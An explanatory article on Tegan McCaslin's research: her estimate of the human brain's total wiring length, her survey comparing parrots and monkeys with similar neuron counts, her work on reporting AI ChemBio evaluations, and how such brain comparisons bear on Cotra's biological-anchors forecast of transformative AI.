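# Tegan McCaslin: Brain Comparisons, Biological Anchors and the Forecasting of AI Risk

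## McCaslin's career and her estimate of the brain's wiring

Tegan McCaslin is a researcher who has worked on forecasting artificial intelligence (AI) and its risks. In 2018 and 2019 she measured and compared brains for AI Impacts, a project that studies when AI might reach human level and what would follow. There she looked for evidence about future machines in the anatomy and behaviour of animals, including humans. She later worked at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict uncertain events and how they could do it better. Her evidence at FRI came from the judgements of AI experts and of people with good forecasting records.

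### Career

Katja Grace and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano founded AI Impacts in 2014. McCaslin came to the field without formal training. In *Forecasting could use more gender diversity* (2023), a post signed with only her first name, she recalled that she had done some writing and general research before friends persuaded her that AI mattered and one of them gave her a job forecasting it. Her article on the brain's wiring appeared in March 2018. A study of whether birds and primates with similar numbers of neurons are similarly intelligent followed in February 2019, and AI Impacts lists it under *Animal intelligence*.

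In December 2022 McCaslin posted the announcement introducing the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). It named a core team of six, including McCaslin and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research on forecasting accuracy FRI wanted to put to practical use. The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and skilled forecasters debated threats to humanity, had just finished, and McCaslin co-wrote its 2023 report. Work had begun in May 2022 on conditional trees, a method for finding forecasting questions whose answers would change people's minds. McCaslin was first author of the resulting report, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). In the summer of 2023 she also mentored newcomers to AI forecasting in a programme run by FRI and the research group Epoch, according to their announcement.

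By 2025 she had moved on to how AI companies report their safety tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for the documents that companies publish alongside new AI models. It covers benchmark tests of whether a model has knowledge or skills that could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. A company following it would state how many questions a test contained, print an example, describe how human experts had scored, and say what result would have proved its conclusions wrong. The standard applies only to the reporting, so a full description of a badly designed test could still score well.

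Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, then applied the standard to reports on three models from that spring: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports included an example question. One case shows how much a missing detail can matter. On a virology troubleshooting test, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1, which suggests no improvement. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single right answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every right answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format had probably hidden a real improvement. Both 2025 papers list McCaslin's affiliation as "Independent".

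### Why an AI forecasting group would measure a brain

The human brain is a working example of general intelligence, and its size and energy use can be measured. If its computing power were also known, a forecaster could guess how much computation a machine of similar ability would need and when that much would become affordable. A biological anchor is a quantity from biology used in this way. Researchers usually measure the computation used to train an AI system in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication. The best-known forecast of this type, the 2020 biological anchors report, came two years after McCaslin's wiring article.

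Counting operations, however, leaves out the work of moving results from one place to another, which in a large computer can take more resources than the arithmetic. Christiano proposed that AI Impacts look into this for the brain. In a blog post that accompanied the article, McCaslin (2018) asked how big an obstacle "hauling information around" would be for engineers who had already dealt with the computing.

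The group had made an earlier attempt in 2015, using a benchmark called traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a computer can follow the links in a network. The links represented the brain's synapses, the junctions where nerve cells pass signals to each other. But the benchmark's networks may not closely resemble the brain's, so the next step was to estimate the total length of the brain's real connections and how much of that length runs short or long distances.

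McCaslin had expected the estimate to take a Sunday afternoon, but it took her more than forty hours. Neuroscientists had published few of the numbers she needed. As she remarked, they are mostly not trying to build a brain out of metal and plastic, so they have had little reason to add up the length of its wiring. Even the number of neurons was somewhat uncertain. McCaslin used 86 billion rather than the 100 billion long given in textbooks, which one author could not trace to any primary source published before the late 2000s.

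### The short fibres

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals mainly through dendrites, which are short branching fibres close to the cell body. It sends signals out along an axon, a single fibre that usually branches and can be much longer. The cortex is the outer part of the forebrain, and in mammals its neurons lie in layers. Birds have a counterpart called the pallium, where the neurons form clusters. In humans the cortex takes up 82% of the brain's volume but holds 19% of its neurons, about 16 billion. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, a smaller structure at the back of the brain.

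Nobody can trace every fibre in a brain, so in AI Impacts' *Transmitting fibers in the brain*, McCaslin estimated the short fibres in two ways and checked whether the results agreed.

The first route starts from the density of fibres in a piece of tissue. In a 1998 book, Braitenberg and Schüz had examined electron microscope images of rodent cortex (rats, in most of McCaslin's article, and mice in one sentence). They worked out what share of each image axons and dendrites filled, measured how thick the fibres were, and arrived at 4 km of axon and 456 m of dendrite in every cubic millimetre. For the average neuron they gave 10 to 40 mm of axon, counting all its branches, and 4 mm of dendrite. McCaslin took the bottom of the axon range and multiplied by the neuron count of the human cortex:

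16 billion × (10 mm + 4 mm) = 224 billion mm = 224,000 km

She rounded this to "at least 220,000 km", though the top of the same range would give 704,000 km.

Going from rodents to people raises a further problem, because the cortex of a small animal has three to ten times as many neurons per cubic millimetre. McCaslin noted this but thought it did not matter, because cell bodies are so small that they hardly change the density of the fibres around them. That is a fair point about density, but the calculation above uses length per neuron. If a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains as much fibre as a rat's but only a third to a tenth as many neurons, each human neuron must have three to ten times as much fibre, and the minimum rises to somewhere between 670,000 and 2.2 million km. McCaslin also could not see how Braitenberg and Schüz had derived their lengths per neuron from their densities.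 She accepted the lengths because her other method gave similar ones, so her estimate depends mostly on that method.

The second method uses the shapes of human cells. Between two thirds and 85% of the neurons in the cortex are pyramidal cells, or 10.5 to 13.6 billion cells. McCaslin downloaded data on 2,130 human pyramidal cells from NeuroMorpho.org, an online database of neuron shapes, and computed the length of their fibres. The dendrites averaged 3.4 mm per cell. Axon length was harder to estimate because only 243 of the cells had any axon on record, and many of those were incomplete. The recorded axons averaged 11.5 mm, but their lengths clustered around 0.1 mm and 20 mm, and she judged the longer value more realistic. Adding about 3 mm of dendrite gives 23 mm per cell, or 240,000 to 310,000 km for all the pyramidal cells together.

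This fits the 220,000 km from the first route, though the fit depends on her choice of 20 mm. With the plain averages, the pyramidal cells would come to only 156,000 to 203,000 km. Her choice seems right, since an axon that breaks off after a tenth of a millimetre is little evidence of how long a whole one is. But some of the 20 mm axons may be incomplete too, in which case her figure for the cortex is too low. The rodent comparison also suggests that it is too low.

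The cerebellum is easier, because most of its neurons are of one simple type. It has about 50 billion granule cells, 58% of all the neurons in the brain. Each has a few tiny dendrites and an axon in the shape of a T, whose stem climbs towards the surface of the cerebellum and whose crossbar runs for about 6 mm. McCaslin's sum was:

50 billion × (6 mm crossbar + 0.6 mm stem + 0.045 mm dendrites) = 332 billion mm, or about 330,000 km

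The length of the stem is a guess, but it has little effect on the total, which depends almost entirely on the 6 mm crossbar. The layered sheet that the stem runs through is less than 1.2 mm thick, and a stem spanning its full thickness would add only 9% to the total.

The remaining cell types add 65,000 to 110,000 km. For several of them, McCaslin guessed a length from the size of the cell, reasoning that there were too few of these cells for a more precise figure to change the result.

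### The long fibres and the total

To separate long fibres from short ones, McCaslin counted every myelinated fibre as long. The brain wraps its long axons in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up signals. Myelin would be wasteful on a short fibre, because it takes up space and prevents the wrapped stretch from connecting to its neighbours. The myelinated fibres make up the brain's white matter, which lies apart from the grey matter where the short connections are.

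The total length of the myelinated fibres in white matter comes from one study, by Marner and colleagues in 2003. They cut preserved brains into slabs, took needle samples at random points, stained thin slices of the samples and looked for the dark rings that myelin leaves around a fibre. They then multiplied the length of fibre per unit volume by the total volume of white matter, which gave 149,000 km for women and 176,000 km for men.

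McCaslin could check only part of this. The corpus callosum, the thick band that joins the two halves of the brain, has 200 to 250 million fibres, and the tracts within the halves have about as many. At roughly 10 cm each, 500 million fibres total 50,000 km. Wen and Chklovskii estimated in 2004 that the average long connection is about as long as the cube root of the brain's volume, or 10.6 to 11.4 cm, which gives some support to the 10 cm figure. McCaslin assigned the remaining length, about 100,000 km or more, mainly to the cerebellum and the structures beneath the cortex, but she could not confirm this.

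| Part of the wiring | Estimated length (km) |
|---|---|
| Cortex, short fibres | 220,000–320,000 |
| Cerebellum, short fibres | 390,000–420,000 |
| All short fibres | 610,000–740,000 |
| All long fibres | 150,000–180,000 |
| Whole brain | 760,000–920,000 |

McCaslin estimates that the brain contains roughly 850,000 km of wiring, about 80% of it short-range and 20% long-range. By this estimate, the cerebellum's granule cells alone account for almost two fifths of the total.

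McCaslin had less confidence in the long-range total than in the others because she could not judge how reliable the needle-sample method was, and no second method confirmed its result. As indirect support, she noted that long fibres make up about 14% of the wiring of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain that includes the cortex, which is not far from the 20% for the whole brain. This is weak evidence, since there is no obvious reason why the two shares should match. The short-range total also has weaknesses, and if the cortical figure is several times too low, the long-range share falls well below 20%.

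### What the lengths mean for computers

McCaslin wrote that the lengths "can't really tell you anything on their own", and the AI Impacts article makes the same reservation about communication in computers generally. The resources a connection requires depend on the machine. Long-distance traffic could be the main bottleneck in one brain-like computer and trivial compared with short-distance traffic in another. A total in kilometres does not show which case is more likely, and it does not convert into FLOP.

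She expected the figures to be most useful to someone with a specific design in mind, especially a massively parallel one, in which many processors work at once and must keep exchanging results. That person would also need to know how much information the brain's fibres carry, which the article did not estimate.

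## Neuron count or brain architecture: the 2019 study of birds and primates

A year after the wiring article, McCaslin studied what makes one species more intelligent than another. Across animals, intelligence tends to rise with brain size, but large brains may also be better organised than small ones. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), for which she did the research, analysis and writing, sorts the explanations into two classes. "More is Better" explanations attribute higher intelligence to more brain tissue, neurons or synapses, while "Structural Improvements" explanations attribute it to a better-built brain, such as one with a relatively large forebrain or a better arrangement of cells. McCaslin thought both kinds of change had contributed to higher intelligence, but nobody knew how much of the difference between species came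 from each.

### Why birds and primates

Separating the effects of neuron count and architecture requires comparing animals with similar numbers of neurons but different cortical architectures, meaning different arrangements of neurons in the cortex or pallium. Monkeys' brains all follow much the same plan, so they need to be compared with another group, such as birds. The ancestors of birds and mammals diverged more than 300 million years ago, and the bird pallium is organized in clusters rather than the six layers of most mammalian cortex. No other group with a different architecture has whole-brain neuron counts in the range of monkeys. Birds fit so many neurons into a small skull because the cells are small and tightly packed. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues, 2016) found that parrot and songbird brains contain on average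 twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass.

If primates turned out to be far more intelligent than birds with the same number of neurons, that would suggest that good brains are hard to design, and that this difficulty held evolution back more than the need for resources to grow and feed neurons did. If the two groups did equally well, at least two architectures would work. McCaslin added, more speculatively, that working architectures might then be fairly easy to find, given enough neurons.

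Evidence from birds also avoids a selection effect. Only an intelligent species can ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, so human intelligence is weak evidence that it evolves easily. High intelligence in a separate lineage would be much stronger evidence, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in 2012.

### Four animals and a survey

McCaslin needed birds and primates with known neuron counts in the same range. Only five primates qualified, and there were few reports of behaviour for three of them. That left the squirrel monkey, with 3.2 billion neurons in its whole brain, and the owl monkey, with 1.5 billion. She matched them with the blue and yellow macaw (3.1 billion) and the grey parrot (1.6 billion). The rook, a member of the crow family, would have matched the owl monkey just as well, but the two parrots are about as closely related as the two monkeys, with some 30 million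 years of separate evolution in each pair.

In McCaslin's earlier analysis of laboratory tests on primates, a twofold gap was roughly the smallest that reliably produced a difference in measured intelligence. The gap between typical squirrel monkeys and owl monkeys may be smaller than that. The squirrel monkey count came from two animals whose brains averaged 30.2 g, compared with 24.0 g for 216 animals in other sources. The two owl monkeys had slightly light brains, at 15.7 g compared with 17.2 g. If neurons increase in proportion to brain mass, as they roughly do across primate species, typical squirrel monkeys would have about 2.5 billion neurons and typical owl monkeys about 1.6 billion, a ratio of about 1.5.

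Researchers had given few laboratory tasks to both birds and primates in the same form, so McCaslin used behaviour in the wild. Reader and colleagues had taken a similar approach in 2011. They counted published reports of tool use, social learning and related behaviour in primates, and found that the counts correlated at 0.7 with laboratory results. McCaslin searched English-language journals for observations of any species in the four genera and summarised each animal's behaviour in up to eight areas of life. She left out anything that involved training or interaction with people. This excluded the best-known evidence about grey parrots, the studies of Alex, a captive bird who could name the colours of objects.

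Where possible, she removed details that would identify an animal as a bird or a primate. She also asked about "cognitive complexity" instead of intelligence, because people often confuse intelligence with rationality or with being well adapted.

The pilot version went to 12 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and to a panel of six: McCaslin, Paul Christiano, Katja Grace, Carl Shulman, Finan Adamson and Chris Olah. They rated behaviours on a ten-point scale, then used a five-point scale to rate how much evidence about intelligence each area contained. The panel put the squirrel monkey first, the macaw close behind, the grey parrot third and the owl monkey last. The panel's ranking was hardly an independent check, since McCaslin had compiled the descriptions and knew which animal was which.

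She then cut the questionnaire to four areas and gave it to 104 Mechanical Turk workers. She dropped those who had understood the instructions poorly, which left 77. The article's headline figure of 83 participants equals these 77 plus the panel of six, though McCaslin did not explain the number.

### The size effect comes from tool use

The table gives the differences between average ratings in the final survey. A plus sign means the animal named first scored higher, and an asterisk marks differences with a p-value below 0.01. The first two columns of figures compare large with small brains, and the last two compare primates with birds of similar whole-brain neuron count.

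| Area of behaviour | Squirrel monkey vs owl monkey | Macaw vs grey parrot | Squirrel monkey vs macaw | Owl monkey vs grey parrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +3.7* | +3.6* | +0.1 | not compared |
| Navigation and shelter | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0* | +1.0* |
| Social dynamics | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.9* |
| Care of young | not measured | −0.4 | +0.1 | not measured |

McCaslin correctly reported that the two large-brained animals outscored the two small-brained ones once she had weighted each area by its importance, but almost all of the effect comes from the first row, tool use. In the other three areas the size differences are small, none is statistically significant, and some favor the smaller-brained animal. Averaging navigation and social dynamics gives the larger-brained monkey an advantage of 0.05 points and the larger-brained parrot none. Participants also rated tool use as the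 most informative area, 0.6 to 1.0 points above the others on the five-point scale, which increased its influence on the weighted result.

Overall, participants did not consistently prefer monkeys or birds, partly because two opposite differences cancelled out. Both monkeys scored a point above their matched parrots on navigation and shelter, while both parrots scored nearly a point above their matched monkeys on social dynamics. So outside tool use, participants distinguished birds from monkeys more clearly than they distinguished large brains from small ones.

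McCaslin did not take this as evidence of specialised intelligence, because navigating in the air may require different skills from navigating on the ground. Ornithologists and primatologists also record different things. Primatologists had written a great deal about the meaning of calls, for example, while ornithologists had treated the subject more casually.

### Absence of evidence

Much depends on how McCaslin scored tool use. She found no report of owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools in the wild, so she followed the convention among researchers of treating tool use as absent until somebody observes it. She invited readers who disagreed to regard the two scores as a lower bound. She also acknowledged that comparing tool use with nothing may have inflated the difference, since the small-brained animals probably had some subtler problem-solving behaviour that field workers had not reported.

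There were other explanations for the missing reports. Grey parrots can use tools in captivity, and both small-brained animals are warier of new objects than their larger-brained relatives. Squirrel monkeys were much better studied in the wild than either small-brained animal, but macaws were not, so unequal research effort does not easily explain the difference between the two parrots.

Later work gives more reason to doubt that a species can't use tools just because nobody has reported it. Bastos, Claessens and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence of self-care tooling and phylogenetic modeling*, searched YouTube for parrots using tools and found 17 species that the scientific literature had missed, raising the known total from 11 to 28. One was *Psittacus timneh*, from the same genus as the grey parrot. All the birds were pets scratching themselves, most often with a moulted feather, and nobody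 has reported wild parrots doing this. McCaslin's rules would have excluded the videos, so her score would not change, but it seems to reflect what biologists had seen in the field more than what the animals could do.

The same study offers some support for a link with brain size. Bastos and colleagues built a statistical model that allowed for how much researchers and video makers had observed each species, and found that parrots with large brains for their bodies were more likely to use tools. McCaslin's hypothesis, however, was about the absolute number of neurons rather than relative brain size.

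### Untrained raters and four genera

McCaslin knew that asking strangers to rate animals was unusual, but she defended the method on the grounds that people are moderately good at judging each other. In earlier studies, ratings of intelligence correlated with test scores at 0.6 for spouses, 0.3 for acquaintances and 0.38 for strangers who had watched a short video of someone reading aloud. She conceded that people have more experience of human behaviour and can judge humans partly by signs of status that reflect many earlier judgements. But the survey covered more areas of behaviour than an acquaintance would normally see, and its participants had no reason to compete with the animals. She expected somewhat weaker results than for human subjects, "but not radically so".

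That is a reasonable guess, but nobody had tested it. In her companion post, *Primates vs birds* (2019), McCaslin wrote that she was impressed to find some agreement among the participants, but that she had not validated the method against anything. She suggested trying it on animals whose ranking is more certain, such as humans and chimpanzees. Agreement alone is weak evidence that the method works, since people who read that one animal uses tools and another does not are likely to rank them the same way.

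The literature was also thin in places. Much of the material on grey parrots came from two sources by a single author, and there was too little on how owl monkeys care for their young to include them in that part of the study. McCaslin argued in the post that scientists prefer to study the most complex behaviour, which often displays the most intelligence. That preference helps if every species gets a fair amount of attention, but these four did not.

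Direct tests of macaws and grey parrots have given mixed results. Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017), in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, placed food in a transparent tube with both ends open. A bird succeeded if it reached in through an end instead of pecking at the wall. Great green macaws succeeded in 59% of trials, blue-throated macaws in 51% and grey parrots in 34%, which fits the order in McCaslin's survey.

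A test of patience gave the opposite result. The birds could eat a sunflower seed at once or wait for a walnut. Grey parrots waited up to 29.4 seconds on average, compared with 20 seconds for great green macaws and about 8 for blue-throated macaws, according to the Max Planck Society's *New 'marshmallow-test' in parrots*. Krasheninnikova, Berardi and colleagues (2019), in *Primate cognition test battery in parrots*, gave four parrot species a broad set of tasks designed for primates and found no difference between the species. But the parrots performed at chance level throughout, so the tasks may not have suited them.

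Because the study covered only four genera, any of these differences could have a cause unrelated to neurons. The large-brained and small-brained animals in each pair also differ in diet, habitat and temperament. McCaslin said that so few genera made strong conclusions difficult, and suggested adding crows and the monkeys of Africa and Asia.

### McCaslin's conclusion and Alexander's

McCaslin concluded that the data did not support the idea that one architecture is greatly superior, and that they "weakly" supported the idea that birds and primates with similar neuron counts have similar abilities. In the post she said that even a definitive ranking of the four animals would not prove that birds and primates get the same performance from each neuron. More broadly, she remarked that evolution seemed to have achieved a lot by "just throwing more neurons at the problem".

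The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander went further in *Neurons And Intelligence*, a 2019 Slate Star Codex post about the research. He wrote that the survey suggested the different organisation of cortex and pallium "doesn't matter much", and that intelligence comes surprisingly close to being a function of neuron quantity. He was struck that participants had rated the larger-brained bird above the smaller-brained monkey. They rated the bird 3.6 points higher on tool use and 1.4 points higher on social dynamics, but rated the owl monkey 1.5 points higher on navigation and shelter.

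McCaslin had matched her animals on neurons in the whole brain, but Alexander argued mainly from neurons in the cortex. His reason was that elephants have more neurons than humans overall but, by his figures, only 5 billion in the cortex, compared with 15 billion in humans. He noted an awkward exception in the pilot whale, which has 37 billion cortical neurons according to one study. He also quoted a review by Dicke and Roth, who argue that the density of neurons and the speed of signals between them matter as well. His inference that the abilities of brain-like AI might grow with computing power is part of the debate over biological anchors.

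### Matching on cortical neurons

The choice between whole-brain and cortical neuron counts changes the meaning of the survey, because neurons are distributed differently in parrot and primate brains. Mammals have most of their neurons in the cerebellum. According to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, while mammals have 0.26 in the cortex for each one in the cerebellum. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) puts the pallium's share of all brain neurons at 62% in parrots and the cortex's share at 19% in primates.

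For McCaslin's animals, these averages give about 1.9 billion pallial neurons for the macaw and 1.0 billion for the grey parrot, against 0.6 billion cortical neurons for the squirrel monkey and 0.3 billion for the owl monkey. The monkey figures are rough, since 19% is also the human share and small monkeys may well differ. Even if their true share were twice as high, each parrot would still have clearly more neurons in this region than the monkey McCaslin paired it with. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term 'bird brain'* (2016) also reports that the macaw has more forebrain neurons than the macaque, a monkey with a brain the size of a lemon.

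If cortical neuron count is the right measure, the parrots should have outperformed the primates they were paired with, but they did not. This would suggest either that primates get more from each cortical neuron or that the survey was too coarse to detect the parrots' advantage. The result for the squirrel monkey and the grey parrot also becomes harder to explain, because participants put the monkey 3.7 points ahead on tool use even though the two species are closer in cortical and pallial neuron counts than in whole-brain counts.

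McCaslin recognized that the cerebellum complicated the comparison. She suggested that mammals might use their extra cerebellar neurons for thinking, which would make the whole-brain count a fair basis for comparison, or that those neurons might be a poor use of space. The survey could not show which was true, so its finding of rough equality holds only for whole-brain counts.

### Later research on bird and primate brains

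Research since 2019 has strengthened the case that intelligence does not need a mammalian cortex. Güntürkün and colleagues reviewed studies of crows, parrots and apes and concluded that the birds match great apes across a wide range of mental abilities. The bird equivalent of the prefrontal cortex, which handles working memory and rules, has no layers.

The two architectures are more alike than they seemed in 2019, however. McCaslin's article describes the bird pallium as having no layers or columns, but researchers have since found both in its sensory areas, which make up more than half of its volume. Only the areas for association and movement consist of clusters. Her comparison is therefore weaker evidence that very different designs work equally well.

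Neuron count alone does not explain the birds' success either. A raven has 1.2 billion pallial neurons and a kea, a New Zealand parrot, has 1.28 billion, while a chimpanzee has 7.4 billion in its cortex. If their abilities are equal, the birds achieve them with about a sixth of the neurons. Güntürkün and colleagues propose, in a list they call speculative, that four features matter: many neurons in the areas that connect sensing with action, a region that works like the prefrontal cortex, a rich supply of dopamine to the association areas, and flexible patterns of activity in working memory. Three of the four concern how the brain is organised or operates. Birds and mammals evolved them separately, which suggests that some parts of the design are hard to replace, even if cortical layers are not.

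McCaslin also assumed that a bird's neurons probably used about as much energy as a mammal's, but researchers have since found that pigeon neurons use about a third as much. Birds may therefore look much better when compared by brain energy use than by neuron count.

Within birds, the number of pallial neurons does seem informative. Güntürkün and colleagues cite an analysis of 111 species in which it was the best predictor of complex cognition. Yet it predicts performance on some tasks badly. In the transparent tube test, parrots averaged 45%, while ravens and their relatives had averaged 96% in an earlier study, despite similar brain sizes and neuron densities. Kabadayi and colleagues concluded that their results did not support the prediction based on pallial neurons. They also had doubts about the task, because some macaws seemed to touch the tube out of curiosity. When only touches aimed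 at the food were counted as errors, the great green macaws' score rose to 77%, still well below that of the crow family.

Evidence from primates is similarly uneven. In *The lemur baseline* (2020), Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler gave three lemur species the same 16 tasks that other researchers had given apes and monkeys. Overall, the lemurs did worse than the apes and monkeys on physical problems but equally well on social ones. The three lemur species did not differ significantly in average performance, though a ruffed lemur's brain is twenty times the size of a mouse lemur's. Tool use was an exception. Only one of 55 lemurs solved that task, and in earlier work chimpanzees had beaten macaques only on tool use and spatial problems. McCaslin's participants may therefore have chosen a good indicator in tool use, even though the field reports measured it badly.

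Two papers from 2025 object to the general approach. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* argues that the correlation between neuron counts and cognitive performance is too noisy to infer an animal's behaviour from, particularly when the groups compared are distantly related and differ in body mass and brain organisation. Birds and primates fit that description well. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticises the view that the cortex or pallium is an onboard computer that works separately from the senses, movement and emotion, and differs between species mainly in capacity. If that criticism is right, even a better survey with more species would not establish what a neuron count measures.

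## Can brain comparisons support biological anchor forecasts?

A forecaster who uses the human brain as a yardstick for AI has to assume that the quantity of hardware in a brain matters more than the way evolution arranged it. McCaslin's study of birds and primates bears on that assumption. Getting from her animals to AI takes five steps:

1. Birds and primates have different cortical architectures.
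2. With similar neuron counts in the whole brain, they are similarly intelligent.
3. More than one architecture therefore works.
4. Workable architectures may therefore be fairly easy to find, given enough hardware.
5. The brain's computing power is therefore a useful guide to how much computation AI needs.

McCaslin's article for AI Impacts contains the first four steps, though she considered her evidence of similar intelligence weak and her view of how easily workable architectures can be found speculative. She did not take the step to AI's computing needs. Scott Alexander moved towards it in his 2019 post about her research, and forecasters who use biological anchors assume something like it for their own reasons.

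### How far the bird evidence reaches

Bird and mammal brains are two arrangements of much the same parts. Pyramidal cells are the most abundant neurons in mammalian cortex and are also common in the bird pallium, because both groups inherited them from an early vertebrate. Birds and mammals also share the spinal cord, hindbrain and midbrain, and probably the lower part of the forebrain. A computer chip has none of these parts, so even a perfect result for birds would be only indirect evidence about AI.

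McCaslin worried that the shared structures might do preparatory work that any good cortex depends on. In response, she pointed to the octopus, which has advanced cognitive abilities but shares no brain structures with birds or mammals. This makes it unlikely that all intelligence needs a vertebrate midbrain. However, she had not compared octopuses with vertebrates of similar neuron count, so the example helps show that several designs work, but not whether they work equally well.

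McCaslin saw the mammalian cerebellum as another possible test. It shares neither cell types nor layout with the cortex, and resembles the cortex far less than a bird's pallium does. If mammals use the cerebellum for thinking, as she suggested they might, very different tissue can do what the cortex does. That would be better evidence for flexible design than the survey provides.

The selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom described is also a problem for the claim that good architectures are easy to find, so testing that claim requires a second lineage. Birds provide one, but only for the roughly 300 million years since their ancestors split from those of mammals. Any difficult steps that evolution took earlier, such as the first neurons, are part of both groups' ancestry, so the selection effect still applies to them. The octopus lineage branched off much earlier, so it provides evidence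 about more of these steps. Neither birds nor octopuses provide evidence about the step from monkey-like to human intelligence.

Birds also provide no example of their brain architecture working at human scale. A human brain has about 28 times as many neurons as a macaw's. McCaslin suggested that bigger bird brains may be absent because flight limits a bird's weight, because few niches reward a larger brain, or by chance. She also accepted that the bird design might stop scaling. That possibility matters most for forecasting, since a forecaster needs to know whether extra hardware keeps helping far beyond the sizes already observed.

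Finally, something that evolved easily may still be hard to engineer, because evolution tested designs on vast populations over hundreds of millions of years. A report on the brain's computing power, published by the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), points out that the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's way. The report's estimates are evidence that a given amount of computation would be enough with the right software, which may be very hard to create. If McCaslin's speculation were true, the software would be less of an obstacle, and that is probably the most that evidence from birds could contribute to a biological anchor.

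### Cotra's six anchors

According to *Biological Anchors* (2022), a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, in 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher there, to report on when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra narrowed the question to the year in which a developer might be able to afford the computation to train a transformative model. She defined a transformative model as a single model whose many copies would affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

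*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) does not appear to cite McCaslin, and McCaslin does not appear to have commented on the report, but their arguments are related. Paul Christiano, who proposed the wiring research and sat on McCaslin's survey panel, was also one of Cotra's two technical advisers.

Cotra began with a central estimate that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which the model processes as much data as a person does in one second. From the proportions of existing neural networks, she inferred that such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. She then calculated the training computation as

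training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

Here F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K × Pᵅ is the number of training examples the model needs, with α at about 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. For grammatical English the horizon may be a single word, while for learning a new skill over months it could be a year or more. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and used it to define three separate anchors.

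| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-based network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-based network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
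| Long horizon | Brain-based network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six anchors are too low. She also ruled out amounts of computation that developers had already used by 2020, and gave less probability to amounts slightly above them, because a company would probably have already built a transformative model if so little computation were enough.

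Comparisons between species serve mainly as a check on this framework. Cotra reasoned that if it was right, the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and she saw no obvious conflict with the facts. But it is hard to tell what would conflict with that prediction without a scale that covers bees, mice and language models. McCaslin had called the lack of validated measures of animal intelligence a significant bottleneck, and that lack also limits this forecast about AI.

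### Converting brains into machines

Cotra allowed for AI being less efficient than the brain, by a factor of ten for running a model and about a thousand for the lifetime anchor. She drew partly on a brief investigation by Christiano, which found that human technologies tended to be 10 to 1,000 times worse than their natural counterparts in energy use and 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in manufacturing cost. Cotra likened running a brain to the energy use of a living thing, and a lifetime of learning to producing one.

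In 2026 David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, objected that most of the reference points had little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given a very similar answer twenty years earlier or later. They included dialysis machines compared with kidneys, solar panels compared with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a computer chip. Alexander repeated the objection in *Open Thread 422*. It seems a serious problem, because the forecast reduces the required computation each year as algorithms improve. If the starting figure does not depend on the algorithms of 2020, it is unclear which year's progress to start counting from. Studies like McCaslin's cannot supply the missing conversion rate, since they compare brains only with other brains.

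### From computation to a date

To turn these requirements into a date, Cotra needed to know how fast effective compute would grow. Tom Davidson published a successor to her model in 2023, and his Open Philanthropy report defines effective compute as software multiplied by physical compute. For example, one FLOP with 2025 software might be equivalent to ten with 2020 software.

According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra projected three trends. Algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years up to a maximum of 1% of the largest economy's output. With these trends, the probability of transformative AI was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which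 Cotra rounded to 2050.

Cotra announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), where she described its particular estimates as "very much in flux". By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040. FRI and Rose Hadshar later compared XPT forecasts with the model's inputs.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the defence of the method

The best-known critic of biological anchors is the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rejected the whole approach in 2021. Alexander retells the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a paradigm change that nobody could express as a gain in algorithmic efficiency, much as people could not build an aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920. He also thought that if current methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

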